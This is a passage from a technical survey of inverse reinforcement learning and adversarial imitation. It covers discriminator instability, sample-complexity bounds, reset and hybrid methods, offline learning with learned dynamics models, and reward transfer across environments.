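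Alternating updates are difficult because the discriminator and the policy each train against the other while it is changing. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial IRL to language models, explains that one discriminator update per policy step leaves the discriminator under-trained, so its reward is noisy and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. The paper's remedies are to train the discriminator on stored samples from many rounds, update it several times per policy step, and cap the rewards. The cap matters because AIRL's reward rises without limit as the discriminator assigns a higher probability that a pair came from the expert. At a probability of 99.9%, the reward is 6.9.

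*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) looks instead at the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. AIRL's formula is symmetric. A pair that is twice as common in the expert's data as in the learner's gets a reward of about 0.69, and one that is half as common gets about -0.69. A variant called FAIRL rewards pairs that the learner visits slightly more often than the expert, and steeply penalizes pairs that the expert visits much more often. The paper uses an automatic search for a better formula, in which each candidate is scored by how far the trained policy's rollouts are from the demonstrations.

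Reusing old data reduces the amount of interaction adversarial training needs more than it reduces the instability. The learner can rescore stored transitions whenever the reward changes, and algorithms such as soft actor-critic can learn from an earlier policy's transitions. On the deterministic HalfCheetah, DAC scored almost three times as much as GAIL with a tenth of the interaction. But a discriminator trained on stored transitions compares the expert with a mixture of past and present policies. On the random version of HalfCheetah with 10 demonstrations, DAC's average score was 10 with a spread of 457, and Zhan and colleagues also describe its training as unstable.

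Another approach is to stop training two networks against each other, as Zeng and colleagues do. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) notes that such methods are more stable in practice, but that most of them do not control how far the reward moves in each round. It controls changes to the reward much as TRPO limits changes to the policy. In each round it builds a simpler function that lies above the true objective and touches it at the current reward. Any new reward that lowers the simpler function from its value there also lowers the true objective. *SR-Reward* (2025) separates the two updates more completely by learning the reward independently of the policy, though both train at the same time.

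Training can be unstable even without a discriminator. IQ-Learn trains a single soft Q-function that represents both the policy and the reward. Zeng and colleagues found its training unstable and could not reproduce its published scores on two of the five robots. The reward they extracted from it scored $-1$ on the disabled ant.

### What the software supports

The open-source library *imitation*, which HumanCompatibleAI publishes, reflects the difference between sweeping over states and sampling them. Its list of algorithms marks which kinds of states and actions each one accepts:

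| Algorithm | Discrete | Continuous | Information about the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | Yes | No | Transition table |
| GAIL | Yes | Yes | Rollouts |
| AIRL | Yes | Yes | Rollouts |
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | Yes | Demonstrations only |

The library's defaults guard against some of the problems above. According to the documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the library updates the discriminator twice per round. It also stops with an error if episodes differ in length, because when an episode ends can reveal information about the reward. After training, a user can retrieve the reward without its shaping term. The expert policy must also be stochastic, according to the page. This fits AIRL's form, in which $f$ would have to fall to minus infinity for any action the expert never takes.

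*Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the library for its limited variety of algorithms, particularly the lack of offline ones and ones that learn a model of the environment. CleanIL, the alternative it introduces, includes both.

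## How much interaction is needed, and of what kind

Ho and Ermon measured how much interaction GAIL used on nine simulated tasks, and theorists have since studied how much a learner needs in general, which depends on its goal. A learner that only has to perform as well as the expert can ignore the parts of the environment that neither it nor the expert visits. Finding out which rewards explain the expert's behavior also requires learning where the actions the expert did not take would have led.

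### Matching the expert's performance

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, prove how much data is enough to match a deterministic expert in a finite MDP. Their algorithm, MB-TAIL, needs

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^{3/2}|S|}{\epsilon}\right)\ \text{expert trajectories and}\quad \tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3|S|^2|A|}{\epsilon^2}\right)\ \text{episodes of its own.}$$

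Here $H$ is the horizon, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable shortfall from the expert's total reward, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. The $\tilde O$ notation omits constant and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on $\delta$, the permitted probability of failure.

Suppose an episode has 25 steps, there are 100 states and 4 actions, and the learner may fall short by 0.5 out of a maximum total of 25. The table shows the bounds for these numbers without their hidden factors, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

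| Method | Transitions | Demonstrations | Example | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Known | $H^2\lvert S\rvert/\epsilon^2$ | 250,000 | None | 0 |
| MIMIC-MD | Known | $H^{3/2}\lvert S\rvert/\epsilon$ | 25,000 | None | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | Unknown | $H^2\lvert S\rvert/\epsilon$ | 125,000 | None | 0 |
| OAL | Unknown | $H^2\lvert S\rvert/\epsilon^2$ | 250,000 | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\epsilon^2$ | 62.5 billion |
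| MB-TAIL | Unknown | $H^{3/2}\lvert S\rvert/\epsilon$ | 25,000 | $H^3\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\epsilon^2$ | 2.5 billion |

MIMIC-MD, a 2020 algorithm that requires the transition table, needs as many demonstrations as MB-TAIL. Apart from the hidden factors, a learner without the table therefore needs extra interaction but no extra demonstrations. In this example, online apprenticeship learning (OAL), the best earlier method for unknown transitions, needs ten times as many demonstrations as MB-TAIL and 25 times as many episodes.

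By these bounds, MB-TAIL needs 100,000 fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning but uses 2.5 billion episodes, which would rarely be worthwhile. But each bound describes the worst case for its own method, and the problems that are hard for cloning differ from those that are hard for adversarial imitation. *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2021) examines Reset Cliff, a small problem that shares key features with simulated robot tasks. Adversarial imitation did much better on this problem than its worst-case bound, and the paper's analysis suggests that it can also do much better than cloning.

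MB-TAIL works in five steps:

1. Explore the environment without any reward, and fit a transition model $\hat P$ to the results.
2. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
3. Build a policy that copies the expert in every state of the first half and acts at random elsewhere, and run it.
4. Estimate the expert's occupancy measure. For trajectories that stay within the states of the first half, use the frequencies from step 3. For all others, use the frequencies in the second half of the demonstrations.
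5. Run the IRL loop inside $\hat P$, with value iteration as the planner, until the learner's occupancy measure matches the estimate.

The exploration in step 1 has to produce a model that accurately predicts the value of every policy under every bounded reward. This requirement is demanding, but once it is met the learner doesn't need to explore again, however often the reward changes. In the example, step 5 may take a million rounds without further interaction with the environment.

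Step 4 reduces the number of demonstrations needed. A deterministic expert reveals its action in a state the first time it goes there. After that, only the environment's randomness makes the expert's next state uncertain, and the learner can sample that itself. It needs the expert's recordings only for trajectories that leave the states where the expert's action is known, and these become rarer as demonstrations accumulate. The number of demonstrations therefore grows as $1/\epsilon$, rather than $1/\epsilon^2$ as with plain counting.

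On Reset Cliff with 100 demonstrations, MB-TAIL came closer to the expert than OAL for the same amount of interaction. After about 500 interactions, it also beat the methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, which had to estimate the transitions from the demonstrations. The billions in the table are evidently very pessimistic for a problem like this one. If the designer can group states that share the same rewards, transitions and expert actions, the number of groups replaces $|S|$ in both bounds.

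### Identifying the rewards with query access

A learner that wants to explain the expert can aim for the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for its members. At step $h$,

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}P_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-c_h(s,a).$$

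The $V_h(s)$ can be any numbers, with $V_{H+1}=0$. The penalty $c_h(s,a)$ is zero for actions the expert takes and any non-negative number for the rest. The first two terms are potential shaping, and the last term makes the other actions no better than the expert's.

To use the formula, a learner needs only the transition probabilities and a list of the expert's actions. Errors in the probabilities cause errors in the reward. In the two-state problem, suppose R is worth 10 at the next step and L is worth 0. Estimating that a move succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8 then shifts the reward for moving by 1.

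This also explains the number of samples. The values $V$ can be as large as $H$, so an error in $P$ can grow by a factor of $H$ on its way into the reward. Since sampling errors shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, each state, action and step needs about $H^2/\epsilon^2$ queries, where $\epsilon$ is now the error allowed in any single reward. There are $H|S||A|$ such combinations. The estimate must also hold for every choice of $V$ at once, which adds a further term in $|S|$:

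$$\frac{H^3|S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+|S|\Big).$$

Metelli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants. They also prove that a simple algorithm does almost as well. It queries every combination once per round and stops when all the error estimates are small enough. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$.

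The guarantee fails if the reward must depend only on the state. Suppose the expert's action leads to state X with probability 0.501 and otherwise to Y, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. The expert must then value X at least as much as Y, but an estimate of 0.499 instead of 0.501 would imply the opposite. Metelli and colleagues show that the true and estimated sets of state-only rewards stay far apart however small the error in $P$ becomes. They add that this limits recovery of the whole set from estimated transitions but does not make state-only rewards unlearnable in general.

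### Identifying the rewards from episodes

A learner with episodic access has to walk to a state before it can try an action there. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm, AceIRL, that plans these walks:

1. From the visit counts so far, calculate how wrong the reward could be for each state, action and step.
2. Find the exploration policy that should most reduce the resulting uncertainty about policies that could still be optimal.
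3. Run it for a batch of episodes, recording the transitions and the action that the expert recommends in each visited state.
4. Update the estimates, and stop once the remaining error, measured from the start state, is small enough.

Step 2 is a convex optimisation problem, so standard solvers can handle it. With rewards between 0 and 1, AceIRL needs at most about $H^5|S||A|/\epsilon^2$ samples, where $\epsilon$ now refers to the value of the resulting policy. Lindner and colleagues derive the same bound for uniform queries, so the weaker access does not increase the worst-case bound.

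The experiments sometimes required many samples. The table gives the average number needed before the learned policy fell short of the best policy by less than 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Environment | Uniform queries | AceIRL | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 10,780 | 17,840 |
| Chain | 78 | 142 | 161 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 48 | 45 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 21 | 22 |

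In Four Paths, the agent starts in the middle and must follow each path to learn how hard it is to travel. Query access lets the agent sample the far end directly, which explains the nearly sixfold difference. In random MDPs, every state is easy to reach, so clever exploration has no advantage. The batch size in step 3 also affects how many samples are needed. AceIRL needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths when it replanned every 200 episodes instead of every 50.

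Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) argue in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that AceIRL's measure of success does not properly account for errors in the estimated transitions. They construct problems where it gives a perfect score although the estimated rewards are far from the true ones. Their measure compares a policy's value under the true reward with its value under the estimated reward, averaged over the states the policy visits. The averaging is unavoidable without query access, because a learner cannot check the reward in a state that it almost never reaches.

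Their algorithm for episodic access first explores without a reward, as MB-TAIL does, and then estimates the feasible set from the data it collected. For small $\epsilon$ it needs about $H^4|S|^2|A|/\epsilon^2$ episodes to recover the whole set. This is $H^2$ times the bound for query access when both are counted in single transitions, or 625 times in the 25-step example, although the two guarantees measure error differently.

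The proof covers only $\epsilon$ below $H^{-9}(|S||A|)^{-6}$. In the example with 100 states and 4 actions, this bound is less than $10^{-28}$. The theorem therefore shows how the number of episodes grows as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, but it gives no usable estimate of how many are needed at ordinary accuracy.

### Identifying the rewards from recordings

Zhao and colleagues also treat the offline case, in which the learner works from previously collected episodes that record the expert's action in each state. The learner estimates $P$ from frequencies, applies the formula for the feasible set, and subtracts a penalty that is larger where the data are thinner. With high probability, the estimated reward is never higher than the true one, so planning with it does not favor situations that the data barely cover.

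This takes about $H^4|S|^2C^\star/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The coefficient $C^\star$ measures coverage by averaging, over state-action pairs, the ratio of how often the policy of interest visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. It is 1 if the data come from that policy, and infinite, leaving no guarantee, if the policy visits a pair that the data never include. The bound for episodic access has $|A|$ in place of $C^\star$, because a learner that can explore can collect data that cover every policy well.

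Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set can be impossible to learn, even from infinitely many recordings, because some alternative actions may never appear in them. They therefore replace it with two sets that a learner can estimate. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal whatever the unseen transitions are, and the outer set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal for at least one possible version of those transitions.

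The simpler algorithm, IRLO, estimates the transitions and tests whether a given reward belongs to each set. The amount of data it needs from an exploring policy grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$. The number of expert demonstrations does not depend on $\epsilon$, because they only have to include every state that the expert visits. If the rarest of these states appears in 1% of runs, about 300 demonstrations will include it with 95% probability.

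A more cautious version, PIRLO, allows for all transition models close to the estimate. With high probability, its inner set contains only feasible rewards and its outer set contains every feasible reward, even with limited data. This caution adds a term that grows with $H^6$ to the bound. A designer can use the two sets to classify a reward from any IRL method as feasible, infeasible or undecided.

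Lazzati and colleagues call their last result "a bitter lesson". The inner set contains the rewards a learner can be sure of. When the only data come from the expert, every reward in this set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative, so learning from these rewards is close to cloning. Suppose a driver always pays a toll to save an hour. A reward that penalizes paying the toll is a natural explanation, but it is not in the inner set, because the recordings do not show that the free road is slower. Data from an exploring policy that also took the free road would remove this restriction.

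Even a perfectly known feasible set does not determine which reward to use in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose using the average reward over a bounded part of the set and derive a formula for it. They choose the boundary carefully because averaging over rewards between −1 and 1 implicitly treats some expert policies as more likely than others.

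### Why the policy search explores too much

A learner has to leave the expert's path to identify rewards, but not to match the expert. Even when the goal is only to match the expert, the usual inner loop explores almost as widely as identifying rewards would require. Suppose a tree has 20 successive choices between left and right, and so about a million leaves. The expert always goes left, and the current reward is 1 at the expert's leaf and 0 everywhere else. A learner that starts at the root and ignores the demonstrations while searching for a policy has to find that leaf by trial and error.

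*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that standard IRL can need on the order of $|A|^H$ interactions to come within half of the best possible value. This is consistent with MB-TAIL's polynomial bound because that bound grows with the square of the number of states, and the tree has about two million states.

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) identifies a second source of wasted interaction. The reward update only has to find a reward under which the expert scores higher than the learner, and some quite different policy may score higher than both. The planner then searches for that policy, but by the time it succeeds, the reward has changed and a different policy is best. Methods that take small policy steps, such as GAIL, have the same problem. In the first 100,000 steps of training,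 Ren and colleagues saw the changing reward repeatedly create new gaps between the learner and the expert.

They prove that the planner can aim lower. Suppose the learner's policies trail the expert by at most $\epsilon_\pi$ on average, each under the reward of its own round. Then an equal mixture of these policies trails the expert under the true reward by at most

$$\epsilon_\pi+H\,\epsilon_f,$$

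where $\epsilon_f$ measures how much worse the chosen rewards were at exposing the learner's shortfall than the best fixed reward would have been. Standard update rules make $\epsilon_f$ shrink towards zero over many rounds. The true reward is one of the fixed rewards in the comparison, so a learner that keeps up with the expert under the chosen rewards cannot be far behind under the true one. Nothing in the argument requires an optimal policy for any reward.

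### Restarting from the expert's states

With reset access, the learner can start its attempts where the expert has already been. Swamy and colleagues' method MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming) learns a separate policy for each time step, beginning with the last:

1. Restart the environment in a state that the expert visited at step $h$.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already learned for the later steps until the episode ends.
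3. After many such attempts, choose the policy for step $h$ that leaves the smallest gap to the expert under the least favourable reward.
4. Move to step $h-1$ and repeat.

In the tree, the learner first starts one choice away from the expert's leaf and compares two leaves. It then starts one level higher, having already learned the choice below. A few attempts per level are enough, so 20 levels take dozens of attempts instead of a million.

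The general guarantee requires a number of interactions that is polynomial but large. Each time step needs a number proportional to $H^3|A|^2/\epsilon^2$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and the final policy falls short of the expert by at most $\epsilon H^2$. Getting within half of the value in a two-action tree could therefore take about $16H^8$ interactions. This is far more than the number of leaves at 20 steps, but far less at 100 steps, where it is about $10^{17}$ interactions compared with $10^{30}$ leaves.

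The factor $H^2$ in the shortfall is the method's main weakness. The learner trains only in the expert's states, so one early mistake can take it to a state it has never trained in. Swamy and colleagues prove that this $H^2$ worst case can occur, and behavioural cloning has the same worst case. MMDP still has an advantage over cloning because it can learn from its rollouts which mistakes matter. Suppose an agent must stay in the top two of three rows, the expert always keeps to the middle, and the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. Cloning copies the expert and goes straight at the first step, whereas MMDP learns to move up first so that the later slip is harmless.

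For practical use, Swamy and colleagues propose FILTER, which mixes restarts from expert states with ordinary starts. The ordinary starts let the learner practise recovering from its own mistakes. They found FILTER more efficient than standard IRL on simulated control tasks. It still requires resetting the learner to expert states, so it suits simulators better than physical robots.

### Mixing expert data into the policy search

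A learner without reset access can still use the expert's transitions as training data. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) describes two ways to do this in any IRL method whose policy learner reuses old transitions. One adds the expert's transitions to the learner's replay buffer. The other uses the expert's next action, instead of the learner's, when estimating the value of a recorded state. With either method, the learner can find out that the expert's states are valuable before it reaches them.

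*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested the first idea on four simulated robots. With the expert's transitions in the store, an existing IRL method needed 0.7 to 1.5 million environment steps to reach 90% of the expert's performance, significantly fewer than without them.

Ren and colleagues give this approach a guarantee. Each round of their method HyPE does the following:

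1. Update the reward to widen the expert's lead over the current policy.
2. Run the policy from the usual start, and combine the new transitions with a batch of the expert's.
3. Fit a Q-function to the combined data under the current reward, and use it to improve the policy. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $M$ times.

Under its assumptions, the policy search falls short of the expert by an amount proportional to $H^2/\sqrt M$, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many repetitions. These assumptions are strong. The class of Q-functions must be rich enough to represent the result of every update, the learner's policy class must contain the expert's policy, and the environment must have a certain low-dimensional structure. HyPE works in more environments, but resets give a stronger guarantee on how much interaction is needed.

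Their second method, HyPER, recovers the benefit of resets by learning a simulator. It fits a transition model to the learner's and the expert's data, then improves the policy inside the model, where it can restart from the expert's states. In the real environment, it only has to run the current policy from the usual start. The guarantee now includes a term proportional to $H^2$ times the square root of the model's error, so HyPER suits environments whose dynamics are easy to learn.

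On simulated walking and running robots with 64 demonstrations, both methods approached the expert's performance in fewer steps than FILTER and standard IRL, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. HyPER ran for 150,000 environment steps and the others for a million. Ren and colleagues suggest that their methods beat FILTER because they learn from the expert's actions as well as its states.

In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to find its way through a large maze. FILTER and the other interactive baselines scored zero. HyPE made some progress but did worse than behavioural cloning, and beat it only when Ren and colleagues added resets in the real environment. HyPER beat cloning without such resets, and needed only about a tenth as much interaction as HyPE with resets to match cloning. Swamy and colleagues had earlier reported good results with FILTER on such mazes, but those runs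 also mixed expert data into training. Restarting from the expert's states was therefore not enough on its own in this maze.

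## When no environment can be run

A learner that has only recordings cannot correct a learned simulator with results from the real environment, as HyPER does. It can fit a transition model $\hat P$ to the recordings and run the usual loop inside that model, or skip the policy search and work out the reward from the expert's action probabilities.

### What a wrong model does to the reward

The simplest offline method first estimates the transition model $\hat P$, by counting transitions in a small problem or by training a neural network to predict the next state in a large one. It then fixes $\hat P$ and uses it as a simulator. This simulator predicts a next state for any action, including actions that nobody recorded, and its errors carry over into the learned reward.

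In the two-state problem, suppose the learner assumes that "move" always succeeds, when it really succeeds 80% of the time. In this model the agent can always reach either state from either state, so the better action is worth exactly $\theta$ more than the other at both decisions. The expected number of arrivals is therefore $2\sigma(\theta)$, which equals the expert's 1.2 at $\theta=\log1.5\approx0.41$. With the correct transition table, the estimate is 0.86. The wrong model gives a lower estimate because it treats the expert's failed moves as evidence of a weaker preference for R.

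The policy that goes with this reward is also too weak. It averages 1.06 arrivals in the real environment, and replanning for $\theta=0.41$ with the correct table gives 1.04.

A learner that fits the expert's actions instead of the arrival count makes a smaller mistake. The expert takes the better action with probability 0.695 at the first decision and 0.666 at the second. Under the wrong model, both probabilities must equal $\sigma(\theta)$, and the best fit is $\theta\approx0.76$. Failed moves still count as attempts to reach R, so errors in the transition probabilities can affect maximum likelihood very differently from feature matching.

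For the general case, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on the difference in value between the learner and the expert:

$$|J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_E)|\le\frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,(C+1)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon_P}.$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is the average of $-\log\hat\pi(a|s)$ over the expert's actions, and $\epsilon_P$ is the relative entropy between the true and modelled next-state probabilities, averaged over the expert's visits. $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward plus the entropy bonus. $C$ is the largest ratio, over state-action pairs, of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's, so it is infinite if the learner visits a pair the expert never visits.

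The model error is multiplied by the square of the effective horizon. At $\gamma=0.99$, with $C=1$ and $R_{\max}=1$, two policies can differ in value by at most 200, and the second term falls below that only when $\epsilon_P$ is below about 0.00005. A model that gives 99.9% probability to an outcome that is certain already has an error of 0.001. The bound is pessimistic because it covers the worst case, but it explains why a model that predicts single steps well can still be poor for planning long tasks.

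### Estimating reward and dynamics together

An expert who plans well takes the dynamics into account, so the expert's choices provide information about them. Suppose moves in the two-state problem succeed with an unknown probability $q$. The better action's value then exceeds the other's by $q(2-q)\theta$ at the first decision and by $q\theta$ at the second, and these differences are the log-odds of the expert's choices. Dividing the first difference by the second cancels $\theta$ and leaves $2-q$. The expert's log-odds are 0.826 at the first decision and 0.688 at the second. Their ratio is 1.2, so the learner can infer that $q=0.8$ and $\theta=0.688/0.8=0.86$ without observing any outcomes.

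Estimating $q$ this way requires a lot of data. With 100 recorded runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, which is too large to be useful, and reducing the error to 0.05 would take more than 9,000 runs. Counting how often the expert's moves succeeded gives an error of 0.04 from the same 100 runs. Inferring dynamics from behaviour is therefore most useful for transitions that the recordings rarely or never contain.

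Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, combine the two kinds of evidence. They choose the reward weights and the transition parameters that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)+\log P_\theta(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The second term fits the recorded outcomes. The first also depends on the transition parameters, because the soft policy comes from planning with them. If the expert chooses an action more often than the current estimate predicts, an update can raise the action's reward or its probability of leading to a valuable state. Each round runs soft value iteration and then a second recursion that computes the derivative of every Q-value with respect to every parameter, so the method works only for small finite problems. The formulation allows the expert to have mistaken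 beliefs about the dynamics, but the experiments assumed the expert knew the true dynamics.

Herman and colleagues tested the method on a grid made from a satellite image. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, so the expert had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer but more reliable routes. The learner estimated nine sets of outcome probabilities along with the reward. It needed far fewer demonstrations than maximum causal entropy IRL with a transition table counted from the same demonstrations, and its transition estimates were more accurate. Its advantage remained when Herman and colleagues applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image. Relative entropy IRL did worst, probably because of its bias in random environments.

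Joint estimation has an ambiguity of its own. If the recordings covered only the second decision in the two-state problem, the log-odds would determine only the product $q\theta=0.688$. A weight of 0.86 with moves that succeed 80% of the time would fit exactly as well as a weight of 0.69 with moves that never fail. Wei and colleagues point out that a learner cannot in general separate a high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics without some further restraint. Their restraint is a weight $\lambda$ on the recorded outcomes:

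$$\mathbb E_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log\hat\pi(a|s)+\lambda\log\hat P(s'|s,a)\big].$$

Choosing a large $\lambda$ means assuming that the expert understands the environment well. On a 5 by 5 grid with one goal cell, Wei and colleagues represented the reward as a probability distribution over possible goals. With $\lambda=0.001$, the learner gave the true goal a probability of 0.21, and its model allowed diagonal moves towards the goal, which the real grid did not. With $\lambda=0.5$, the probability rose to 0.43 and illegal moves became rarer. The two-stage method reached 0.36, and its illegal moves had no particular direction. Wei and colleagues compare the $\lambda=0.001$ learner to Herman and colleagues' method. This comparison seems unfair given the tests on satellite images, which gave recorded outcomes full weight and so correspond to $\lambda=1$.

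### Keeping the policy where the data are

A policy search inside a learned model exploits the model's errors as readily as it finds good behaviour. For example, the car manufacturer's customers never braked late on a wet road. If the manufacturer's model wrongly predicts that a car braking late stops at once, a policy trained in the model will brake late and arrive early. The reward update then compares the customers' driving with driving that is physically impossible. Because the customers' journeys take longer, the update lowers the weight on short journeys, even though the customers may value them highly.

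Many offline methods penalise uncertainty. Wei and colleagues describe them as subtracting an amount from the reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong, which keeps the policy close to the recordings. A common way to measure the uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and see how much their predictions differ. An offline version of Zeng and colleagues' maximum-likelihood method uses such a penalty. However, the models may all make similar wrong predictions in an unfamiliar situation.

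Wei and colleagues replace the penalty with a model that adapts to the policy. They show that for a large $\lambda$ and an accurate model of the expert's transitions, the discounted likelihood is approximately

$$\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E\big[V(s_0)\big],$$

where $V$ is the learner's soft value inside the model. Maximising this over the dynamics as well as the reward pushes $V$ down. The recorded transitions hold the model in place where there are data. Elsewhere the model is free to move towards outcomes that are bad for the learner, so the policy trains against the worst dynamics that the recordings permit. Late braking would then tend to lead to a crash in the model.

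Wei and colleagues tested two versions on three simulated robots, each with 10 expert trajectories and one of three larger sets of transitions, most of them from less skilled policies. One of the two versions did best in six of the nine combinations of robot and dataset, and came very close in two more. The penalty method did clearly better in the ninth, which paired a running robot with a larger dataset that covered little of the expert's behaviour. They suspect that worst-case training was too cautious there. They took the scores for the competing methods from an earlier paper. The performance of the version that follows the full likelihood could also swing between near-optimal and mediocre during training.

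In these "offline" tests, the learner had expert demonstrations plus data from other policies that had already been run in the environment. The models used that data to learn what happens when a policy departs from the expert's behavior.

### Carrying a reward to changed dynamics

A reward is most useful when the policy must work in an environment where the expert has never acted. In AIRL's transfer tests, the new policy was trained with rollouts in the changed environment. One 2026 paper examines how missing information about the reward limits such transfer, and another examines how estimation error limits it.

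Potential shaping shows how demonstrations can lack information about the reward. Consider an endless, discounted version of the two-state problem, and add shaping with $\Phi(R)=1$ and $\Phi(L)=0$. An attempt to move out of L then gives an expected bonus of $0.8\gamma$. Suppose the learner has recovered this bonus as part of a reward on states and actions. The shaping doesn't affect behavior in the original environment. But if moves later succeed only 10% of the time, true shaping would give $0.1\gamma$, while the stored reward would still give $0.8\gamma$ and encourage attempts that nearly always fail. No number of demonstrations from the original environment would reveal the problem.

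In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove that, for rewards linear in known features, a learner's shortfall in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on how much the new environment's best policy relies on aspects of the reward that had no effect on behaviour in any of the training environments. More demonstrations in those training environments do not reduce this second part.

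They address this by watching the expert under several different dynamics. The learner tracks which aspects of the reward remain uncertain and selects the environment where those aspects matter most for the next demonstration. The table shows results on small random MDPs after 100 demonstrations. Each result is a method's worst shortfall over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. The table covers two ways of choosing the ten training environments.

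| Method | Uniformly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy. On a set of 100 random mazes, a learner that chose its environments from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same shortfall that it reached with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes where no goal could be reached, because the expert's even wandering there showed that all ordinary cells were worth the same. Villin and colleagues assume that the learner can plan in every candidate environment and obtain new demonstrations there, so their method does not help someone who has only a fixed set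 of recordings.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do work from fixed recordings. They have expert transitions from a source environment and ordinary transitions, from any policy, in the target environment. They settle the ambiguity by assumption, fixing the average reward under an anchor policy in each state. In the simplest case, one action $a_0$ has a known reward $g(s)$. The soft policy satisfies $\log\pi=Q-V$, so in the source environment

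$$V(s)=g(s)-\log\pi_E(a_0|s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_0)\,V(s').$$

This is a linear equation for $V$. After solving it, the learner can compute the rewards of all other actions. In the two-state problem, staying in L at the last decision has reward 0 and the expert does it with probability 0.334, so $V(L)=-\log0.334=1.095$, which matches the value from the backward pass. If the assumed $g$ is wrong, the transferred reward can be wrong however much data the learner has.

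The obvious procedure estimates the source reward first and then plans in the target environment as if that reward were exact. If the fitted source values don't fully satisfy their own equation, the resulting error carries over directly into the target reward. Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together and prove that this removes the leading effect of that error, though errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain.

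They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using "no treatment" as the anchor. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the joint method cut the mean squared error of the target state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The policies hardly improved, with their shortfall falling only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method estimated the target values about equally well but had more than three times the reward error of the two-step procedure. Accurate values in one target environment are therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

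### Reading the reward off the values

The anchor equation found values without searching for a policy. IQ-Learn, a method from 2021, builds on a more general version of the idea. Soft value iteration goes from a reward to a Q-function and then to a policy, and its first equation can be turned round:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Any Q-function defines exactly one reward in this way, and $e^{Q-V}$ is the optimal soft policy for that reward. A learner can therefore search over Q-functions instead of rewards, without an inner loop to find the best policy for each candidate.

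The maximum entropy objective is the expert's total reward minus the best soft value that any policy can reach from the start. Substituting the implied reward gives

$$\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]-\mathbb E[V(s_0)]=\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

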